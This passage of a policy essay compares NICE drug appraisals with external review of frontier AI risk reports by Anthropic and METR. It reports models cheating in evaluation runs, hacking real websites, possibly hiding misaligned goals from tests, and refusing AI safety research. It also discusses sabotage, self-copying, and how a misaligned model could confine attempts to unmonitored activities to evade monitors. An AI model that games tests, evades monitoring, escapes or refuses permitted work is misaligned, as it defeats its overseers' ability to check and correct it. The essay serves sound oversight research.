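A compromise is to build one model for a disease, independently of the companies, and use it for every new treatment. NICE calls this a disease-specific reference model. Its developers check it before use, and companies can then use the executable version in their submissions. This would give companies less control over the model's structure without making reviewers build a new model each time. It would work less well for a medicine that changes the course of the disease in a way the developers had not anticipated.

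### The committee's power to refuse

The review group can't approve a medicine, reject it, set its price or compel a company to accept a correction. Companies take its criticisms seriously because the committee can refuse to recommend the medicine, and without a recommendation the NHS has no duty to fund it.

The audit of 100 appraisals shows how strongly companies respond to the threat of refusal. Companies sent NICE new work in 58 of the 67 appraisals with a negative draft (87%), but in only two of the 14 with a positive draft, where they had little reason to argue further.

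A company can also give up, and patients may then lose a treatment that would have helped them. NICE and the NHS want useful medicines to reach patients, so they too have reason to keep negotiating. The power to refuse works best when the company expects enough sales in England to justify a better submission or a lower price.

Reviewers have less influence when a company has less to gain. In early assessments of medical devices, companies can choose whether to provide information, and a positive recommendation does not oblige the NHS to pay. NICE asks companies to collect more evidence afterwards, usually over three years, and can withdraw its guidance if they don't. Lovell and colleagues still fear that many companies will collect poor data or fail to answer the important questions, because the only clear penalty for poor data is a greater risk of refusal later.

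## What frontier AI developers submit now, and who checks it

Developers of the most capable AI systems decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release, and some publish their reasons. They don't have to persuade a body like NICE first. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several long risk submissions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed three of them in whole or in part. The submissions contain many figures, but their final estimates of risk are words such as "low".

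### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic (2026) says its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", according to the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for managing catastrophic risk. The first report appeared in February 2026. The August edition is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi goes through it claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

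Anthropic considers three dangers in the report. A model might deliberately undermine the organisation using it, which Anthropic treats as a form of misalignment. AI might automate research and speed up progress dangerously. Or it might help someone produce chemical or biological weapons. The most capable system covered is Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally.

The argument about misalignment comes closest to a cost-effectiveness model. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have prevented what they can. It divides this into harm from misalignment it already knows about, from unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and from unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it uses the same formula:

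expected harm = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic describes the inputs to this calculation in words rather than numbers, so a reviewer cannot re-run it. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". It considers severe unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations "very unlikely", and thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it if it does occur. Thezvi points out that the ratings "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions.

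Readers can accept the same wording and still disagree widely about the risk. In a hypothetical example, two readers agree that a kind of misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would prevent most of the harm. The first takes this to mean a probability of 1% and safeguards that miss 10% of the harm, while the second takes it to mean 5% and 30%. If they agree on how bad the harm would be without safeguards, the second reader's risk estimate is 15 times the first's.

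Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or carry out harmful actions without leaving signs that the company would notice. If the claim is true, the fact that Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims also fail if this one is false. The evidence for this claim comes largely from tests in which models were bad at hiding their reasoning or actions, but a model that recognised a test might behave differently in it.

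Anthropic also lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers, and argues that each is unlikely or that its safeguards would be adequate. Thezvi objects that this argument barely covers routes nobody has listed. He also doubts that the company would notice a problem in time. He notes that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI.

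Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its detailed arguments probably still supported "very low". Thezvi leans towards "medium". A NICE committee could ask which input caused such a disagreement and how much changing that input moved the result, but here the two sides can only compare reasons.

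### What a reader could recompute

The report does contain numerical results, many of them about what the models can do. In one test, CoBench, a model has to find the underlying cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The test excludes problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, solves reliably.

| Model or standard | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
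| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level Anthropic associates with fully replacing research staff | 85% |

Model 2 is about 22 points short of the last row. Readers can check that subtraction but not the scores, because the problems are internal to Anthropic and outsiders can't test an unreleased model. The 85% is Anthropic's own judgement. The test also leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which lowers Mythos Preview's score, so the table may exaggerate Model 2's lead over it.

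The monitoring figures bear more directly on risk. Anthropic uses AI models to scan its internal use of Claude for suspicious behaviour. It then filters the alerts, and staff review about 50 cases a week. The filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the categories tested it also removes most of the true alarms. Anthropic argues that this is tolerable because a misaligned model would probably have to act many times to do serious harm, and the monitors would need to catch it only once.

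That argument assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. If monitors had a 40% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one of ten would be 99.4%. But a model that had learned which activities go unmonitored could limit all ten attempts to those activities, and the chance would be close to zero. Anthropic says that some of the gaps in its monitoring are predictable in principle, although its models did not identify the most important weaknesses when asked to guess them. Working out the real probability would require knowing how detection failures cluster, which can't be inferred from the filter's average performance.

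According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its figures for Model 2 than in those for the models in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A test on which every new model scores near the maximum can't show how much more capable the newest one is.

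The company also sets its own risk thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how it changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons before the August report. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might significantly help relevant groups but did not meet the new definition. The company may have good reasons for the change, but a drug company can't redefine NICE's threshold while its product is under review.

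Developers also publish system cards, each covering the release of a particular model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, argued partly by comparison with a more capable model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had rated the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low and had found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. This resembles NICE's cost comparison route, where a company argues that its product is similar to one already accepted. The argument depends on the quality of the earlier assessment, and within weeks Anthropic had published its August report with the higher overall rating.

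### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic tried out this kind of submission in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and one by METR. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts, and agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low.

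In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a *Sabotage Risk Report* on a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages redacted from the public version, and a draft of its internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought the five redactions were reasonable, though it believed Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside.

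METR gave separate verdicts on the report's main claims:

| Claims | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusions (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Low risk from each route to catastrophe (8) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| General claims about the model (4) | 3 | 0 | 1 |

METR was uncertain about one claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic relied on many artificial scenarios to look for such goals, and METR expected the model could often tell they were artificial. Without a study of how this affected the model's behaviour, good behaviour in the scenarios was weak evidence. The three routes on which METR only mostly agreed also depended on these tests.

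While measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR's set-ups and detection methods differed between the two models. The cheating suggested that the tests might have missed other problems, though it did not show that Opus 4.6 had dangerous long-term goals.

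The other main disagreement was about capabilities. Part of Anthropic's argument was that the model was not capable enough to carry out serious sabotage, but METR found very little evidence for an upper limit on what it could do. METR recommended tests that could disprove such a claim, and experiments in which researchers deliberately train a model to hide its reasoning.

Anthropic's private answers changed some of METR's opinions. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that staff had looked at these and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. METR then reduced a significant objection to a minor one. Anthropic also disclosed that an experiment on whether the model could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems and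 had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about this result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other results.

METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and the company returned a revised report six days later. METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones as a result. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had assumed misalignment would arise mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for successful behaviour. METR thought it could plausibly start in other stages. Both before and after the revision, METR judged the overall risk to be very low but not negligible.

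Anthropic's practice may have changed too. METR had recommended that the company expand automated monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all. By August, one of Anthropic's monitors covered most employees' use of the most common agent software without sampling, at least when the model reasoned at length before answering. The company may have planned this anyway. According to thezvi, a METR staff member also tested the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

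METR agreed with the overall conclusion partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is useful evidence, but a reviewer deciding whether to allow the release would not have had it. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review, and METR wants future arrangements to allow only redactions. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR reworded one minor point to protect confidential information about the model's training.

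### A survey of 16 employees

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers part of the February Risk Report, was more critical. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

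The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. At first, three of the 16 people asked said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

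METR found that this was not quite true, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people put the probability below 50% and one gave no clear answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error and to add the word "modest", which the company had left out of its description of the software improvements in the survey question.

Correcting the count left the main weakness in place. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked the same if all 15 people had believed the probability was 40%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

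The wording and the follow-up may also have encouraged low estimates. A label on the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw only summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think the company had applied strong pressure. But it had found in earlier experiments that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work.

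METR also disputed that the conclusion followed from the survey. Even if AI can't fully automate AI research, it might do all the programming, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. Progress could then accelerate enough to cause the dangers Anthropic had described. Different survey results would not address this objection, much as changing the inputs to a medicine's cost-effectiveness model does not add a missing health state.

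If METR had relied only on the evidence in the February report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. A reviewer can therefore accept a conclusion while finding the submitted case for it inadequate. The equivalent at NICE would be a review group rejecting a company's model but still thinking the medicine was good value on other evidence.

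METR did not publish a probability of catastrophe in either of its 2026 reviews, so readers cannot tell how far its objections should move the estimate. METR assessed whether each objection was likely to affect the report's key conclusion and found that none was.

Anthropic has not had the August Risk Report reviewed in this way. Since April 2026 the company's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees its public mission, to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers how to select reviewers, what access they get and what their review should contain. The Next Web reported that the Trust had not requested a review. The August report includes a review by Claude, which raised concerns about one of its arguments, but Claude is Anthropic's own product.

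### Testing a model and reviewing an argument

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. These tests can produce evidence that a developer does not have or would prefer not to find. They don't establish whether the developer's conclusion follows from all the evidence, the main question in METR's reviews.

In the Opus 4.6 report, for example, Anthropic said that earlier models had sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in the UK institute's tests. Opus 4.6 refused much less often. The tests could measure how often a model refused, but METR wanted to know why the rate had fallen, because without an explanation the improvement was weak evidence of better alignment. METR withdrew its objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause, but the public report does not include that explanation.

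A developer can pass every outside test and still draw too strong a conclusion from the results, or argue carefully from tests that miss the most dangerous behaviour. NICE's review groups mostly review the company's argument, because medicines regulators and trial investigators have already produced much of the evidence. In AI, METR often both tests models and reviews developers' arguments, and in its 2026 reviews it used its own test results to judge Anthropic's claims.

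### What the law requires

The main laws require developers to describe the risks of their models but do not make them wait for approval. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of the most capable models.

| Rule | Who receives the submission | Is a numerical risk estimate required? | Can anyone stop a release? |
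|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | No, estimates can be in words or numbers | No approval is needed beforehand, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | The public, while a state emergency office receives summaries of risks from internal use | No | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public and a state office | No | There is no approval stage |

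Under the code, signatories should bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Under SB 53, developers must say how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. An audit can check whether a developer followed its own safety rules without checking whether its risk estimate is right.

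Two other California proposals concern who does the checking. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would have received some legal protection. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors.

In September 2026, some developers also pledged to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work within the company, and several signed an accord at the White House. Embedded evaluators could see more than METR did through documents and written questions. But these voluntary promises don't give any outside body the power to refuse a product, which NICE's committee has.

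### Risk models with numbers in them

Some researchers outside the developers have built models with explicit numbers. The closest to a cost-effectiveness model is the work on cyber misuse by SaferAI, a French non-profit. It has published nine models, each for a different kind of attack. The researchers divide an attack into steps, such as gaining access to a network and then moving through it, and estimate how much AI helps at each one. They combine the results into an estimate of harm, which in simplified form is:

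yearly harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes £1 million of damage, so the yearly harm is £10 million. If AI increases the number of groups to 120 and the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to £18 million, so AI adds £8 million. A reviewer who thinks the success rate would rise only to 2.2% can change that one input and get a total of £13.2 million. The harm added by AI then falls by 60%, to £3.2 million.

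SaferAI's inputs are weaker than those in most medicines' models. The researchers asked human experts, and language models simulating experts, to estimate how a given score on a cybersecurity test would change each input. They then ran the risk models many times, drawing values from the ranges of those estimates. No trial measures how many more criminals would attempt an attack if a certain AI model became available, so SaferAI uses these judgements where a medicine's model would use clinical data.

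An outsider with the formulas and the experts' estimates could re-run such a model without access to a developer's systems. They could find calculation errors, test a lower success rate or see which input matters most. But if the experts share a mistaken belief about how useful AI is to criminals, averaging their answers or running the model thousands of times won't correct it. Checking that belief would take evidence from real attacks or from experiments in which people try to carry out the same steps with and without AI.

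## What a comparable review of AI risk estimates would need

No law requires developers to submit a risk model like SaferAI's, and no committee would use the result to decide whether an AI system can be released. Published proposals for reviewing frontier AI tend to borrow from financial auditing and safety engineering. None seems to be based on NICE, so the part-by-part comparison here is new and untested.

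### A risk model that others can run

The developer would have to submit its estimate as an executable model whose formulas a reviewer can change. In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to release an AI model that could help people carry out one type of attack. The developer estimates the number of successful attacks a year by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards and the chance that it then succeeds. The reviewer accepts the number of attempts but disputes both probabilities.

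| Version | Attempts a year | Chance of passing safeguards | Chance of success after that | Expected events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's base case | 20 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer's safeguard figure only | 20 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Reviewer's success figure only | 20 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Reviewer's base case | 20 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

Suppose the tolerance line is 0.01 expected events a year, or one a century. The developer expects one event in 500 years. The reviewer changes two of the developer's assumptions and expects one in 50 years, which is twice the tolerated rate. Either change alone would leave the risk below the line, so a developer that tested its assumptions one at a time could truthfully report that neither change took the risk over it.

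*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) already presents a more detailed model of this kind, with an interactive version online. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the model, safeguards work by adding to the time an attack takes. Experts estimate how many novices would attempt an attack each year, how long they would persist and how their chance of success grows with the time they spend. Testers then try to get harmful answers out of the protected AI assistant, and the developer measures how long this takes them. If a novice with an unprotected assistant needs 40 days to reach a 1% chance of success, and evading the safeguards takes another 30, the same chance takes 70 days, so a novice who would give up after 60 days never reaches it.

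The formulas are public, so readers can check them for mistakes. The equation for the risk with no AI assistant uses the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake, since the paper defines a separate symbol for the case with no assistant. As written, the equation implies that a protected assistant adds no risk or reduces it, however weak its safeguards. Readers can easily correct this, but they could not find a similar mistake if a paper gave only a rating of "low".

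### A reference case for risk

AI developers can choose their own method and comparator, which NICE's reference case and scope prevent companies from doing. Many developers report marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk in some baseline situation, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that they use different baselines.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. In the invented example, the reviewer expects 0.02 events a year after the release. If the baseline is a world without any AI, with 0.001 events a year, the new model adds 0.019 and exceeds the tolerance line. AI models already on the market may have raised the figure to 0.015, and compared with that, the new model adds 0.005 and passes. Five releases in a row could each add 0.005 and pass, although together they would add 0.025. A reference case could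 require both comparisons, so that the committee sees the total increase as well as the latest one.

The review would also have to make developers define their terms, because a reviewer can't judge an estimate of how often something will happen without knowing what counts as an event and how many people will use the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" covered only DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

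### A tolerance line

Most developers set capability thresholds, meaning that they add certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that these thresholds use capability as a stand-in for risk, without stating how likely or severe the harm would be. A reviewer therefore can't use them to determine how much risk is acceptable once the safeguards are in place.

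The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that AI should eventually have a similar threshold, combining probability and severity, and that regulators should set it through a democratic process. It reports that no AI developer had explicitly set one. Participants in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted separate thresholds for different decisions, such as when a system needs more scrutiny and when its developer should pause.

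A line expressed in events per year would need to specify how severe the events are, because otherwise an attack that kills ten people would count the same as one that kills a million. Averages can also hide the worst cases. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a SaferAI paper, suggests that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount.

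The tolerance line would also differ from NICE's threshold because it would count only harm, whereas an ICER weighs a medicine's cost against its benefit, so a better medicine can justify a higher price. Two AI models with the same risk would be judged the same even if one sped up medical research and the other improved advertisements. A committee could have some discretion to accept more risk for more benefit, as NICE's committees have discretion above £25,000 per QALY, but someone would then have to estimate the benefits as well.

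### Questions and data

A reviewer who doubts the 0.05 in the developer's base case needs to see how the developer arrived at it. For its 2025 pilot review, METR received internal documents and written answers from Anthropic and interviewed key employees. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic as saying that one point "became clear only in response to questions from METR" and that the work sped up some changes in its practices.

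Anthropic agreed to all this voluntarily. NICE can end an appraisal if the company won't cooperate, and it requires companies to sign a statement of full disclosure. AI developers could sign a similar statement covering every dangerous-capability test they have run, including those with unwelcome results.

The safeguard figure in particular needs checking against records of actual use. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons requests did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The same fault switched off logging, so nobody could find flagged conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

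In the invented example, suppose 5% of attempts come through an unprotected channel of this kind and all of them pass. The other 95% face working safeguards and pass 5% of the time. The overall chance of passing is then 9.75%, nearly double the developer's figure, even though the developer tested its safeguards correctly.

An auditor checking whether the developer follows its own rules might find such a gap. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes audits of that kind, though they would not re-estimate the risk. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a broader audit with four levels, graded by how far the auditor has to trust the developer. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second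 level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say that the top two are not yet feasible. NICE needs such a scale less because medicines regulators hold their own copies of much of the trial data.

### The reviewer's own base case

NICE's review groups can end up limited to the structure of the company's model. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers of AI safety cases make their own list of ways the system could cause harm before comparing it with the developer's. Their team of six brainstormed ways a disaster could happen and wrote three counter-arguments to DeepMind's safety case.

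This approach led them to question the case's structure. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, partly because ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing such harm. In response, the reviewers cited two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required anyone to hide anything, which undermines the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, though it doesn't show that an AI model would cause similar harm.

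A missing route can matter more than a disputed input. If the reviewer in the invented example accepted all of the developer's figures but found a second route with 0.009 expected events a year, the total would be 0.011, which is above the threshold.

Reviewers who invent their own scenarios may also exaggerate them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one group write the catastrophe scenarios and another, with the skills of insurance underwriters, estimate their probability and cost. This should help when a scenario is vivid but very unlikely.

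METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the nearest thing to a reviewer's own base case. METR itself assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than responding to one developer's submission. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

### A separate decision-maker and a substitute for the price cut

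METR can disagree with a developer, but it can't stop a release. A reviewer in a system like NICE's couldn't either. A committee would hear both sides, choose which inputs to use and make the decision. This separation lets the reviewer look for weaknesses without weighing the drawbacks of delay. It also lets the committee reject a reviewer's assumption, as NICE's committee did with one of the Liverpool group's quality-of-life weights for eribulin.

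*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a regulator that could eventually decide whether to authorise high-risk models. If tests didn't show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

Those demands would have to take the place of the price cuts used at NICE, since an AI developer can't make a dangerous model acceptable by charging less for it. But the developer can change the factors that determine the risk. On the reviewer's figures, halving the chance of getting past the safeguards to 0.1 would bring the risk down to the tolerance line. The developer could also release the model only to customers whose identity it had checked, and this would be enough if it cut the number of attempts to ten.

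After a price cut, the NHS can calculate the new ICER as soon as it knows the new price. But nobody knows in advance how much a new safeguard will reduce the risk, so the developer has to estimate it, probably with the method that caused the original dispute. To allow for error in that estimate, the committee could require the estimated risk to be below the limit by some margin, or require the developer to test the safeguard before a wider release.

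Some fixes can wait until after the release. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer should keep testing its safeguards, and strengthen them or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. In their example simulation, someone discovers a method that defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a month is soon enough. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days, and neither measure would help if someone had already stolen the model and was running it on their own computers.

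Restricting customers' access also does little about the danger a model poses inside the developer's own company. To limit that danger, a committee would need authority over internal use, including how many employees could use the model and what it could do without supervision.

### Publication and funding

NICE redacts documents mainly to protect prices and unpublished data. An AI review would also have to leave out details that could help an attacker, including transcripts of successful attacks. Many of the numbers could still be public. Attackers couldn't learn how to get past the safeguards from a published 0.2 chance of success, although it might encourage them to try.

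METR already has a method for judging redactions. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR looked at how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether the missing material was important. METR also published the versions of its review from before and after Anthropic responded, with an appendix on how they differed. Brundage and colleagues would let developers correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions. The company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public could get a redacted one. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

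The reviewers' income should not depend on pleasing the developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they propose standard contract terms so that developers can't shop around for a friendly auditor. They would also require people who move between auditing and the industry to wait before starting the new job. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for an oversight body like the one for auditors of US public companies.

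One option, suggested by NICE's arrangements, is for each developer to pay a fixed, compulsory charge to a public body, which would then assign the review to a group on a multi-year contract. The group would receive the same amount whether or not its report was favourable, and it could keep its staff between reviews.

### Where the comparison fails

#### Inputs without trials

A medicine's model usually starts from a trial, if only a short one, but some inputs to an AI risk model can never be measured in a trial. SaferAI's paper on cyber misuse gives the example of the most capable state hackers attacking espionage targets. Researchers can't recruit these hackers for an experiment comparing attacks with and without AI. SaferAI had human experts estimate AI's effect in only one of its risk models, the one for ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. For the others, it used language models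 to simulate experts.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compared human and simulated experts on the same risk model. The simulated experts gave substantially lower estimates of how useful AI models with top scores on a hacking test would be to attackers. If the same gap exists in SaferAI's other models, those models give lower estimates of harm than human experts would have produced.

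The researchers also tested whether an expert would notice bad inputs. They gave a cybersecurity specialist 12 probabilities to check, three of which they had secretly falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person. It also covered only the risk without AI, which specialists can compare with past attacks, and the effect of a new AI model is harder to judge.

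Inputs can also depend on one another. More people may attempt an attack if it is more likely to work, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores this likely connection. If the higher chance of success that the reviewer used attracted 30 attempts a year instead of 20, the expected number of events would rise from 0.02 to 0.03.

#### Rare events

Researchers can check a survival projection after a few years by counting how many trial patients are still alive. Estimates of rare catastrophes get almost no such feedback. If a developer estimates one catastrophe every 500 years and a reviewer estimates one every 50, the chance of ten years without one is about 98% under the developer's estimate and about 82% under the reviewer's. Ten such years would therefore favour the developer's estimate by a factor of only 1.2.

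The earlier steps are easier to check. If testers made 200 realistic attempts to get past the safeguards, the developer's figure would predict that about 10 got past and the reviewer's about 40, so a few weeks of testing could show which was closer. The result would apply to real attackers only if the testers were about as skilled and persistent as the attackers. The testing also wouldn't reduce the uncertainty in the last input, the chance of success after passing the safeguards.

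#### Speed

Barrett and colleagues' team spent about four person-months on the first round of comments alone, working one day a week for three months. Their paper appeared in April 2026, about ten months after DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The delay did no harm because they were reviewing a published paper, but a review meant to come before a release would have to be much faster.

NICE has begun to face this problem itself. The University of Sheffield's *Review of evaluation challenges for novel AI technologies (‘Frontier AI’)* warns that the AI health products NICE may soon have to assess can change after it issues guidance, sometimes without a new version number. The product that patients use may therefore differ from the one NICE evaluated.

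An AI review could save time by keeping one risk model for each type of attack and updating only the inputs that a new AI model affects. SaferAI's method suits this because it links scores on standard tests to the risk model's inputs. The committee's decision could also expire when its assumptions stop being true, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings. For example, an approval might lapse if the developer gave the AI model new tools or testers found a reliable way past its safeguards.

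#### Reviewers

The amount of work looks manageable. If five developers each released four models a year and each release took four person-months to review, the total would be 80 person-months, or fewer than seven full-time staff. Further rounds and several types of risk could multiply that number, but finding people with the right knowledge would be harder than funding the hours. Murray and colleagues needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert to complete a single risk model. Few people understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack, and many of those who do probably work for the developers.

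AI tools might do some of the routine checking. NICE's HTA Innovation Laboratory has studied whether generative AI can help validate and rebuild economic models. A review of AI risk would have to use such tools carefully, because the companies under review make the most capable ones.

#### People outside the transaction

NICE decides for a single health service, the NHS, which can refuse to buy a medicine. The patients who would gain from the medicine and those who would lose other care to pay for it depend on the same budget. When an AI model is sold, the developer and its customers get most of the immediate benefit, while the victims of an attack that uses the model may never have used it themselves. Buyers therefore have little reason to reject a model over the danger it poses to strangers.

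An AI committee would not be acting for a large customer, so it would need legal power over releases. It would also need members who could represent people with no stake in the sale. Its decisions would apply only in its own country. If NICE refuses a medicine that France accepts, English patients are no less safe because French patients take it. But if one country refuses an AI model and another allows it, attackers can use the model against both.

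### Do the numbers give false precision?

Critics could reasonably object that a figure such as 0.002 looks like a measurement but is mostly opinion. Barrett and colleagues had this concern about their own work. They considered publishing numbers for how strongly each piece of evidence supported DeepMind's claims, but used words such as "weak" and "moderate" instead because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

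In the invented example, suppose the chance of passing the safeguards and the chance of success could each be five times higher or lower than the developer thinks. The expected number of events could then be anywhere from 0.00008 to 0.05 a year. A committee that saw only the developer's estimate of 0.002 would think the risk was safely below the line. If it saw the range, it would know that it couldn't tell from the submission whether the risk was below the line.

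NICE's experience suggests that a committee can ask for estimates without having to accept them. In the audit of 100 appraisals, committees gave no preferred ICER in 38% of the drafts. For cenegermin, the committee decided that no robust estimate was possible and still reached a decision. An AI committee could do the same, provided its rules stated in advance what happens when no estimate is plausible. NICE generally makes the company bear the consequences of missing evidence. If an AI committee did the same, a developer that couldn't support its estimate would have to limit or delay the release.

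Describing a risk in words instead of numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty, and it makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage doesn't rise, researchers know they need to revise the model. A prediction of a "significant" rise is much harder to prove wrong. This is a good argument for using numbers to estimate the risk of common cybercrime, because new damage figures come out every year. It is a weaker argument for catastrophes that may never happen, since nobody will be able to score those forecasts.

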